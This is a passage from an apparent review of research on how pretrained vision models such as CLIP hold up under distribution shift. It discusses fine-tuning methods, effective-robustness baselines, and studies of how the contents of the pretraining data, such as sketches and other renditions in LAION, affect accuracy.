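$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\theta_1 + \alpha(\theta - \theta_1)\big),$$

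where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the source data. The second term pulls the model back towards CLIP, and the third keeps the loss low along the line to the fine-tuned model.

| Test set | CLIP, zero-shot | FT | WiSE-FT | MERGETUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 68.3 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 70.6 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 45.1 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1 | 36.6 | 47.6 | 51.6 |
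| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| ObjectNet | 54.2 | 50.5 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

ImageNetV2 copies ImageNet's collection procedure, so a gain there is close to an ordinary gain on ImageNet. On the other four sets, unadapted CLIP averages 57.6%, the fine-tuned model 49.5% and WiSE-FT 57.5%. Averaging the parameters therefore recovered the eight points lost in fine-tuning but added nothing to CLIP's original average. This is disappointing as evidence that the method learned anything from ImageNet about sketches and renditions. It is close to what Wortsman and colleagues set out to do, since accuracy on ImageNet rose by 14 points while the average on the other four sets stayed about the same. MERGETUNE ends about two points above unadapted CLIP on the same four sets. That gain came from training on ImageNet, though part of it may only reflect learning ImageNet's boundaries between similar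 classes.

Other methods hold the model back during training. Cha and colleagues imagine an "oracle", a network that works on every possible domain, and try to maximise the mutual information between its features and those of the trained model, that is, how much one set of features reveals about the other. No such oracle exists, so they let the pretrained network stand in for it. Their method, MIRO, minimises

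$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log|\Sigma| + (z_0 - z)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z_0 - z)\right],$$

where $z_0$ and $z$ are the features of an image in the pretrained and in the current network. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ is learned, and it sets how strictly each feature must keep its old value. (This is the form they use in practice; the general one allows a learned mapping in place of $z$.)

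MIRO's gain over ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) on the five main DomainBed datasets depended heavily on the starting weights. It was 1.7 points with ImageNet weights (64.2% to 65.9%), 6.1 with a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images (68.0% to 74.1%) and 12.6 with CLIP (61.1% to 73.7%). With ordinary fine-tuning, CLIP did worse than the ImageNet network, although it had seen about 300 times as many images. So a good part of the 12.6-point gain comes from avoiding the damage that ordinary fine-tuning did to CLIP. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that using the two larger models is not a fair comparison on the existing benchmark.

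*CLIPood* (2023) preserves CLIP's way of classifying rather than penalising change. Standard fine-tuning puts a new last layer on the image network, whereas CLIPood keeps comparing each image with the text vectors of the class names. This alone beat standard fine-tuning on most test domains. CLIPood also adds a margin to the loss that depends on how closely two classes are related in language, so that training does not push all classes equally far apart. The margin improved results on DomainNet by 1.2%. The method also averages the model's parameters over the course of training.

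Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, argue that the model's output is what matters, and that parameters and features are poor proxies for it. They randomly distort each source image $x$ into a copy $\tilde{x}$, to stand in for unfamiliar data, and add two penalties. One is the squared difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' outputs on $\tilde{x}$. The other is the difference between the fine-tuned model's predictions for $x$ and $\tilde{x}$. With ImageNet as the source and a medium-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16), average accuracy under shift was 59.4% before adaptation, 54.1% after fine-tuning and 63.0% with both penalties. With a CLIP model built on a ResNet-50, theirs was the only one of the eight methods compared that scored higher than the unadapted model.

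Their second penalty does not use the pretrained model. It only trains the model to keep its predictions stable under a distortion, the kind of robustness that domain generalisation research has always tried to learn from source data. On a smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/32), this penalty alone raised accuracy under shift from 45.4% to 48.5%, still below the 49.8% of unadapted CLIP, while both penalties together gave 52.2%. Preservation and learning from the source data each contributed, but neither leaderboard score would have separated their effects.

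Yuan and colleagues also adapted CLIP to iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap images. Their penalties raised accuracy from 64.1% to 78.3% at new locations and from 69.6% to 81.1% at familiar ones. Since accuracy rose at both, most of the gain may simply be better training. The result may still be some evidence that CLIP's features are useful in a more general way, because the unadapted ViT-B/16 gets only 15.2% right at new locations and so has little recognition of the animals to preserve. Testing whether such methods help on poorly covered data in general would take more than one dataset.

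The same ambiguity affects *GIFT* (2026), which applies the idea to object detection. It adapts DINOv2 by multiplying the pretrained weights by reflections $H = I - 2uu^{\top}$, where $u$ is a unit vector. These preserve the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. A second component then rescales individual channels. On street scenes with artificial noise, blur and bad weather, average precision rose from 29.3% with a frozen DINOv2 to 43.5%, compared with 35.6% for the best earlier method. On clean images, it rose from 44.0% to 62.7%, an even larger gain. The adapted detector keeps 69% of its clean performance on the corrupted images, against 67% for the frozen one, so detection improved a lot overall but robustness improved only slightly. On a second benchmark of real weather conditions, rescaling channels without any reflections produced 2.8 of the 5.3 points gained,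 so it is hard to credit the preserved geometry with the whole improvement.

### What pretraining cannot repair

All these methods assume that the pretrained model's behaviour is worth keeping. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, examine when it can help at all. Their theory uses logistic regression, a single layer of weights $w$, on source data that lies within a subspace $W$ of the possible inputs. Gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ ends at

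$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + \mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\,w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the source data. The second is the part of the starting weights that is orthogonal to that data. The second term contributes nothing on inputs inside $W$, so the starting weights affect predictions only outside $W$. Kumar and colleagues' derivation uses the same geometry, which also implies that if the source data contains a misleading pattern, the model will learn it from any starting point.

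Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the prediction with four alterations of ImageNet. Two introduced nothing new at test time. One of these added a colour tint that went with certain classes in training but not in the test, and the other changed how common the classes were. The remaining two introduced new kinds of test image, with random tints or turned upside down. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, CLIP and AugReg, in three ways, one of which was linear probing followed by fine-tuning. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy expected of a model trained from scratch with the same source accuracy. It was substantial on the two new kinds of image and close to zero on the other two alterations, so even linear probing first, which gives fine-tuning a good head to start from, did not protect the models from the misleading tint.

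The gain on upside-down images is also relevant to the dispute with Yu and colleagues. Web photographs are mostly the right way up, so this gain is hard to attribute to pretraining having covered the target. It looks more like the benefit of generally useful features. The gain on randomly tinted images is weaker evidence, because some pretraining procedures alter colours on purpose.

Natural shifts mix images that could have come from the original dataset with images that could not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R by training a classifier to tell those datasets' images from ImageNet's. Across 55 pretrained models, effective robustness was much higher on the images that could not have come from ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, which resembles ImageNet throughout, no model's effective robustness exceeded 1.80%, even with a billion parameters and pretraining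 on two billion captioned images.

Pretraining and removing bias solve different problems. One experiment tested classifiers on satellite images from later years than the training data and measured accuracy in the region of the world where it was lowest. Starting from CLIP helped, and so did retraining the last layer on data balanced across regions. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and using both gave the best result.

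In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Fine-tuning CLIP on the full dataset gave little effective robustness, presumably because the model used gender to predict hair colour. They then fine-tuned it on just 64 images of women, half of which were copies of the other half with only the hair colour changed. This model was both accurate and robust, and it generalised to men better than models trained from scratch. CLIP's features therefore extended to a group missing from the fine-tuning data, but only once gender no longer predicted hair colour in that data.

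### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, found cases where a larger pretraining set left a model less robust after adaptation, though one might expect the reverse if pretrained features are the source of robustness. They used eight alternative versions of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and deliberately corrupted photographs. For each version, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on that version alone and tested it on the other seven. The table gives the average change in accuracy after fine-tuning for one network design (ViT-B/16).

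| Adaptation method | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | ImageNet-21K, 14 million | OpenAI's CLIP data, 400 million | LAION-2B, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | +1.3 | −0.1 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| LP | +0.7 | +0.4 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LP, then FT | +2.3 | +0.5 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +2.5 | −18.1 | −21.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered the average of the model pretrained on LAION-2B from 60.4% to 22.3%. The average of the model pretrained on ImageNet alone went from 41.8% to 43.1%.

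Kumar and colleagues' mechanism does not explain a collapse of this size. All the models had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they began with a head that suited these classes, and training a linear probe first saved only about one point. Hwang and colleagues point to the small size of the adaptation sets. When they fine-tuned a CLIP model on a few images per ImageNet class, its accuracy fell even on ImageNet itself. This drop persisted across learning rates and training lengths, which suggests that a poorly chosen learning rate was not the cause. That had been a plausible explanation because the main experiment used a single rate for nearly every method and model, and Wortsman and colleagues had found robustness to be very sensitive to such settings. Hwang and colleagues leave the underlying cause open.

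Linear probing lowered the LAION-2B model's score by only two points, to 58.4%, well above the ImageNet model's best score with any method. With WiSE-FT, the LAION-2B model scored 38.8%, below the ImageNet model's 45.4%. Whether the larger pretraining set helped or hurt therefore depended on how much of the network the adaptation method left unchanged.

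## The case for judging robustness against everything the model was trained on

A third position holds that accuracy under distribution shift means little until we compare it with what we would expect from all of the model's training, including any pretraining. A classifier that gets better at its task usually gets better on unfamiliar images too, as Yuan and colleagues' did on camera-trap photographs, so a higher score under shift may reflect general improvement rather than a better ability to handle novelty.

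### Accuracy beyond the trend

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One gets 80% right on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one. The other gets 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two sets, while the first model's drops by only 5. The researchers would call the first model more robust.

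To find out how much loss is normal, they collected 204 ImageNet classifiers. Of these, 78 were standard models, trained on ImageNet alone with no special attempt at robustness. Among the standard models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95). The relation is a straight line once both accuracies are on the logit scale, where $\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The baseline is therefore

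$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big),$$

where expit reverses the logit, and linear regression on the standard models supplies $w$ and $b$. Effective robustness, the measure that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, is the accuracy of a model $f$ under shift beyond this baseline:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Suppose the regression gives $w = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, and a model gets 76% right without the shift. The logarithm of its odds of a correct answer, 0.76 to 0.24, is 1.15. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.65, which expit converts to a predicted accuracy of 65.8% under the shift. If the model actually gets 70% right under the shift, its effective robustness is 4.2 points.

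The logit scale matters because drops in accuracy shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. On the same baseline, a model with 95% accuracy should fall to 92.0%, a loss of three points, while the model with 76% should lose ten. Comparing raw losses would make the first model look much more robust, even though both losses are what the baseline predicts.

Effective robustness can rise while a model gets worse on both test sets, as long as it falls less under the shift than the baseline predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model that results from applying some method to $f$, then

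$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

They found a clear case in models trained on images altered to fool them. On a test of small changes between video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they were more robust than their accuracy predicted. But relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 versions, meaning they were still less accurate than an ordinary network.

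Wang and colleagues' results for WiSE-FT, which averages CLIP's parameters before and after fine-tuning, show that its measured robustness depends heavily on the model it is compared with. On the four test sets other than ImageNetV2, its average relative robustness is 8 points relative to the fine-tuned model and about zero relative to unadapted CLIP. Few users would prefer unadapted CLIP, even though its effective robustness on these sets is higher. WiSE-FT scores lower on that measure because it is much more accurate on ImageNet, so any baseline that rises with ImageNet accuracy is higher for it.

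Most methods Taori and colleagues tested gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on more data, but it didn't help reliably. Among the more accurate networks, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points and one trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5, but one trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection lost 0.23. These differences are small, and they are hard to interpret because the baseline uses only ImageNet accuracy, while these networks also learned from other data.

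### Which test set counts as unshifted

The difficulty is more serious with CLIP. Earlier studies found that unadapted CLIP models have far more effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but those studies used ImageNet as the test set without shift. The CLIP models were not trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet was a shifted test set for them.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of unshifted test set determines which models look more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When ImageNet was the unshifted test set, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' trend line and looked more robust. The order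 reversed when held-out YFCC images were used instead.

A model does relatively badly on a test set that doesn't match its training data. The baseline then predicts low accuracy under shift, so an ordinary result looks impressive.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict from two accuracies at once, one for each training dataset. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on the first unshifted test set and $y$ its accuracy on the second, the baseline becomes

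$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big),$$

and effective robustness is again the observed accuracy minus the prediction. Instead of a line, the regression now fits a plane.

They applied this to 15 million captioned web images from LAION, a public collection. The regression used 37 models trained on ImageNet, 14 CLIP models trained on LAION and 56 trained on mixtures of the two. Many of the models were trained on only 5% to 50% of the data, to give a wide spread of accuracies. Shi and colleagues then used the same baselines to assess LAION models that they had fine-tuned on ImageNet, with and without WiSE-FT. The table gives average effective robustness in points.

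| Models | Unshifted test sets | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | ImageNet | −1.21 | −9.45 | −7.63 | −1.90 | −5.05 |
| ImageNet only | ImageNet and LAION | 0.05 | −0.54 | −0.72 | 1.14 | −0.02 |
| LAION only | ImageNet | 1.42 | 9.48 | 8.71 | 4.24 | 5.96 |
| LAION only | ImageNet and LAION | −0.03 | −0.65 | −1.10 | 1.77 | 0.00 |
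| LAION, then FT | ImageNet | −0.12 | −4.45 | 3.47 | −4.07 | −1.29 |
| LAION, then FT | ImageNet and LAION | 0.51 | 2.27 | 7.50 | −2.26 | 2.01 |
| LAION, then WiSE-FT | ImageNet | 1.72 | 13.08 | 16.84 | 1.52 | 8.29 |
| LAION, then WiSE-FT | ImageNet and LAION | 0.81 | 7.40 | 10.21 | 0.31 | 4.68 |

The average for LAION models falls from 5.96 points to zero. This understates the change because the old baseline is a line through all 107 models, and the ImageNet models were five points below it. The two groups were therefore 11 points apart, and the second test set removes nearly all of that gap. The share of variation that the regression explains ($R^2$) also rises, from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues conclude that unadapted CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once we control for accuracy on both kinds of training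 data.

### What the second test set takes away

The near-zero averages are less informative than the rise in $R^2$. If an ImageNet model and a LAION model have equal accuracy on ImageNet, the LAION model will usually do much better on LAION images, so accuracy on LAION indicates which dataset each model was trained on. A regression that includes it can bring both groups' averages close to zero almost regardless of what caused the gap.

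A fairer test is to predict the accuracy of models that were not used in the regression. Shi and colleagues did this with OpenCLIP models trained on all 400 million images of LAION-400M, about 27 times as many as their own models had. These models averaged 22.59 points of effective robustness against the old baseline, but only 1.30 when the baseline used two test sets, although 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R. This is good evidence that the plane describes a real relationship. However, Shi and colleagues also took their LAION test images from LAION-400M and withheld them only from their own models. OpenCLIP had probably trained on those images, which could have raised its LAION accuracy and so lowered its apparent robustness.

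The larger problem is that the LAION test set may contain drawings. Shi and colleagues labelled an image automatically if its caption mentioned exactly one ImageNet class, and they kept 50 images for each of 408 classes. They describe no filter for style, so a pencil drawing captioned "sketch of a tiger" could have entered the test set as a tiger. They assume that ImageNet and LAION images are closer to each other than to a set of sketches, but LAION comes from the open web, where drawings are common.

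Suppose a fifth of the test images are drawings, and two models each recognise 60% of the photographs. The first recognises 30% of the drawings and the second 60%. They score 54% and 60% on the whole test set, and the entire difference comes from drawings. The baseline will then predict a higher score on ImageNet-Sketch for the second model, so part of its advantage on sketches will no longer count as effective robustness. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Adding the LAION test set greatly improved the fit on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but only from 0.849 to 0.906 on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs. The effective robustness of the YFCC models, which learned from Flickr photographs, was also much smaller to begin with, at 3.44 points on ImageNet-R and 1.90 on ImageNet-Sketch.

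Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. If we want to know whether CLIP's training method makes models more robust than their data would predict, the prediction should account for the drawings in that data. The zero then suggests that the advantage came from the data. It doesn't show whether the models recognise sketches because they trained on sketches or because they learned features from varied photographs that also apply to sketches.

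Judging robustness this way is attractive for comparing adaptation methods. Of the two invented algorithms, Retain preserves most of what the model learned in pretraining, and Transfer learns more from the source data. Retain should do better on a test set drawn from the pretraining data, so the baseline would predict a higher target score for it and its lead would shrink. This is roughly the correction that follows from Yu and colleagues' argument. But if the test set contains sketches, Transfer will also do better on those, because it has learned from photographs and paintings how to recognise them, and the baseline would then discount a real gain.

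WiSE-FT is the nearest thing to a practical trial. With LAION models, it keeps 4.68 of its 8.29 points of apparent robustness on the stricter measure, 2.7 points more than ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the people who design methods to preserve pretrained features. But the remaining robustness is concentrated on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and is below one point on the other two test sets. Ordinary fine-tuning also keeps 7.50 points on ImageNet-Sketch, so part of what remains may come from the order of training and not from averaging parameters. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may lower a model's accuracy on LAION images, and therefore its predicted accuracy on sketches, faster than it lowers its actual accuracy on sketches. The regression behind that prediction included no models trained on one dataset and then the other. Shi and colleagues draw no definite conclusion about WiSE-FT, because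 it is unclear what the training distribution of an averaged model is.

The new measure also requires knowing the training data and being able to draw a test set from it, which rules out OpenAI's original CLIP, whose data is private. Covering more than two datasets would require more test sets and many more trained models. Among models trained on the same data, the new measure can reverse the old ranking. For LAION models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.65 on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet but −0.49 on ImageNetV2 and −0.27 on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend using both measures when models share training data. This is usually the case when comparing adaptation methods, since all the methods start from the same weights.

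Researchers who control the pretraining data can examine its effect more directly. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), CLIP models trained on a wider range of domains showed higher effective robustness, with the clearest gains on clipart and sketches. The trend also appeared with a transformer image network and with a different training loss, but it was weaker with larger web collections as the base data.

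### Where there is no line to compare with

Both versions of effective robustness require a stable relation between accuracy with and without the shift. Taori and colleagues had already found an exception in ImageNet-A, a dataset of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, and accuracy rose steeply among networks with higher ImageNet accuracy, so a single line did not fit the results.

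In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) studied the setting that matters most here, where a pretrained model is fine-tuned on one dataset (the source) and tested on another (the target). They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures and formed 172 source-target pairs from 36 datasets. Target accuracy rose linearly with source accuracy in only some pairs, such as clipart and sketches in DomainNet. With PACS sketches as the source and photographs as the target, nearly all the networks did about equally well on sketches but differed widely on photographs. With DomainNet's infographics as the source and its quick drawings as the target, every network did badly on the drawings, however well it did on infographics. Between two of the camera-trap sites in TerraIncognita, there was no clear trend.

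On PACS, accuracy on held-out source images can be almost useless for predicting accuracy on the target, so effective robustness computed from it would mostly reproduce differences in target accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues still found that source accuracy was the best predictor when only one dataset was available. Accuracy on other unfamiliar datasets predicted better, so where several target domains exist, they could supply a better baseline.

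Wenzel and colleagues never saw a falling line, in which networks that do better on the source do worse on the target. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that such cases exist and that earlier studies missed them because of how they chose their models. They took ten networks trained to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. For most networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at a new one. When they kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling lines vanished and the vertical pattern from the earlier study appeared. They also found falling lines on four of five further datasets. This is convincing evidence that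 such cases exist, though one of those datasets, Waterbirds, deliberately swaps the backgrounds of land birds and water birds between training and test.

Models with higher source accuracy can also do better on a target dataset overall but worse on some groups of its images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched for such groups. The groups made up about 75% of the target images in a chest X-ray dataset, 30% in VLCS and 25% in TerraIncognita, but only 6% in PACS. Because the search looks for this pattern, the percentages don't show how common it is in an ordinary sample. But they checked the groups on models not used in the search, and on randomly chosen groups of images, target accuracy still rose with source accuracy.

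Salaudeen and colleagues also tested unadapted image-text models on the same groups of images. The relation was again positive, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the source and target images may both be unlike the model's training data, or may both be part of it.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, ask why rising lines are so common. Many algorithms for domain generalisation try to stop a model from relying on patterns that hold in the source but fail in the target, such as a background that usually accompanies one animal. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift tests for such reliance, and show that the strong rising line disappears when these conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show the line. This is a problem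 for effective robustness, which works best where the line is tight. If the argument is right, a tight line suggests that the benchmark doesn't test the ability these algorithms are meant to provide.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pretrained models on tabular data about loan repayment, lead in children's blood and voter turnout. Models that did better without distribution shift tended to do better under it, but on the loan data the two best models under shift were only middling without it. Models listed as pretrained on real data scored slightly higher under shift than those pretrained on synthetic data. Their scores dropped at least as much, however, so Loza and colleagues attribute the advantage to stronger performance without shift. The grouping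 is questionable, because the paper elsewhere describes one of the models listed under real data as trained on synthetic tables.

The relation was much weaker in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026), which evaluated 15 frozen networks on images of white blood cells. Sharma and Tapadiva trained a linear probe on each network's features with images from one dataset, then tested it on three others from different scanners and laboratories. On held-out images from the source dataset, every probe had an F1 score between 0.98 and 0.997, where 1 is perfect. On the new datasets, scores fell by 34–72%. The best network on the source, DinoBloom-L, came tenth of 15 on the dataset with the largest shift, where the rank correlation between source and target scores was only 0.27. The source scores were so close together that a baseline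 would depend on a few dozen test images.

DinoBloom is a family of networks pretrained on blood-cell images. Its pretraining data included all three target datasets but not the source, so with respect to pretraining, it reverses the usual labels of in-distribution for the source and out-of-distribution for the targets.

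## Whether the pretrained model had already seen the test domains

An overlap like DinoBloom's was harder to measure for CLIP because nobody had sorted its web images by style. Researchers can't search OpenAI's data, but they can search LAION-400M, remove part of it and retrain CLIP on the rest.

The pretraining data may contain copies of test images (sample contamination) or other images of the same style or kind, such as pencil drawings of other tigers (domain contamination). A group in Tübingen studied both in LAION and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. It first found that close resemblance to the test images explains little of CLIP's accuracy. A year later, it found that CLIP does well on drawings largely because it trained on drawings.

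### Removing the images closest to the test

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used a CLIP model to turn each image into a vector. They measured the similarity of two images, $s$, as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so identical images have $s = 1$. They found near-copies of 1,553 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889 images (3.1%) in LAION-400M, and of 18 (0.04%) in ImageNet's training set.

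CLIP was more accurate on sketches that were more similar to images in LAION. It recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate there, but only 35% of those whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of about 0.38. This doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, because a typical drawing of a common object will have more near neighbours and also be easier to recognise.

To test for cause and effect, they removed the neighbours and trained CLIP again. They wanted a version of LAION that resembled each test image no more closely than ImageNet does. For every test image $t$, the most similar ImageNet training image sets a limit, and a LAION image $x$ stays only if it respects all these limits:

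$$s(t,x) \;\le\; \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z) \quad \text{for every test image } t.$$

For example, if the ImageNet image closest to a sketched tiger has a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image with a higher similarity to that sketch is removed. The starting dataset was LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without internal duplicates, with ImageNet's training images added so that the closest permitted neighbour was always present. Applying the rule to six test sets at once removed 12.4 million of about 201 million images.

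| Test set | Near-copies in LAION-400M | Near-copies in ImageNet | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (validation) | 0.14% | 2.67% | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24% | 0.10% | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.1% | 0.04% | 50.2 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.99% | 0.35% | 72.9 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07% | 0.13% | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 | 44.0 | 44.4 |

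Accuracy fell by about six points on sketches, five on renditions and at most 1.2 elsewhere. Copies explain very little of the drop on sketches. They affect 3.1% of the images, and if accuracy on these had fallen from 69% to the overall average of 50%, total accuracy would have fallen by only 0.6 points. Most of the drop must have come from removing images that were similar but not copies.

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned CLIP's training data against ImageNet-Sketch alone, CLIP still classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly. The trend for models trained on ImageNet predicts about 14% at the same ImageNet accuracy. They concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features.

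Some of the pruning results suggest that style may matter more than resemblance to particular images. Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell to 69.5% when its own neighbours were removed and to 69.4% when the neighbours of ImageNet-Sketch were removed instead, though the ImageNet-Sketch pruning removed more images (8.3 million against 5.7 million). The two test sets contain different pictures, but both consist largely of drawings and other artwork.

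The rule also controls how close the nearest neighbour is, but not how many neighbours there are. The pruned LAION had 8.9 million images just inside the limit for ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet had 131,000. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that sketches of other objects remained and that they had not measured accuracy on a truly unseen domain. That would have required a classifier that could recognise every image of the domain, and they doubted that anyone could draw the domain's boundary clearly.

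### Removing a whole style

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built such a classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They hand-labelled 19,000 LAION images, mainly by texture. Images with realistic fine texture count as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, as renditions. Collages, images that mostly show text and other unclear cases count as ambiguous.

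They trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and chose one for natural images and one for renditions. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98% of the validation images it selected were classified correctly. At that threshold, the natural-image classifier finds only 41% of the natural images. LAION-200M is so large that they still found 57 million natural images, which form LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions, which form LAION-Rendition.

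The researchers then ran the classifiers on the images left after the pruning experiment. At least 6.4% of them, about 12 million, were renditions. LAION-200M had about 16 million to begin with, so pruning had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions.

The benchmarks also contained images from the wrong domain. Among 1,000 hand-labelled images from DomainNet's photo domain, 111 were renditions, and among 1,000 from its painting domain, 101 were natural images. Holding out one DomainNet domain therefore does not entirely remove its style from the source domains. The researchers also used their classifiers to clean the test sets.

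They then trained CLIP models from scratch on four datasets of about 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on five natural and seven rendition test sets after cleaning.

| Training data | Share of renditions | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | close to none | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | about 8–14% | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural, 13 million images replaced by renditions | 23% | 39.0 | 40.8 |
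| LAION-Natural, 16 million images replaced by renditions | 28% | 38.6 | 42.1 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on a random sample. The two models were about equally accurate on natural images, within one point of each other on the uncleaned test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a similar ratio between the models' accuracies on most rendition test sets when they repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images.

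The missing renditions are the best explanation for the low score. LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images, and the strict threshold could have made it unusually narrow, which might have lowered the score. But the mixed datasets also lack the ambiguous images and draw their photographs from the same collection, and replacing less than a quarter of those photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions while lowering accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

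Only a small share of ImageNet's training images are renditions, at least 0.4% and probably about 1.2%. By contrast with the earlier result, ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet's natural images did about as well on renditions as networks trained on the same number of images from the unfiltered set. This narrows Yu and colleagues' argument about leakage. When a model does well on PACS sketches, earlier exposure to sketches is a likely reason if the model started from CLIP, but an unlikely one if it started from ImageNet weights.

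### Why both results can hold

Pruning removed a drawing of a tiger if it closely resembled a drawing in the test set, but left drawings of lions and of tigers in other poses. A model can learn from the remaining drawings how drawings represent an animal, and from photographs what a tiger looks like. LAION-Natural excludes nearly all drawings, so performance falls much more. Pruning did have only a small effect, but this did not show that CLIP's features extend to a style absent from pretraining.

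In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, a separate group tested this explanation on a smaller scale. They trained CLIP models on similarly sized sets of mostly photographs, with selected drawings and other artwork added, and tested every model on sketches of the same classes.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Clipart, infographics, paintings and quick drawings | 30.1 |
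| The same, plus sketches of objects outside the test's list of answers | 36.9 |
| The same four styles, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

Sketches of other objects and artwork in other styles together closed about 70% of the gap between the first and last rows, although the model had seen no sketches of the tested classes. This helps to explain why CLIP lost so little when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed only the closest neighbours. (The comparison is approximate, since the sketches in the third row came from ImageNet-Sketch and those in the fourth from DomainNet.)

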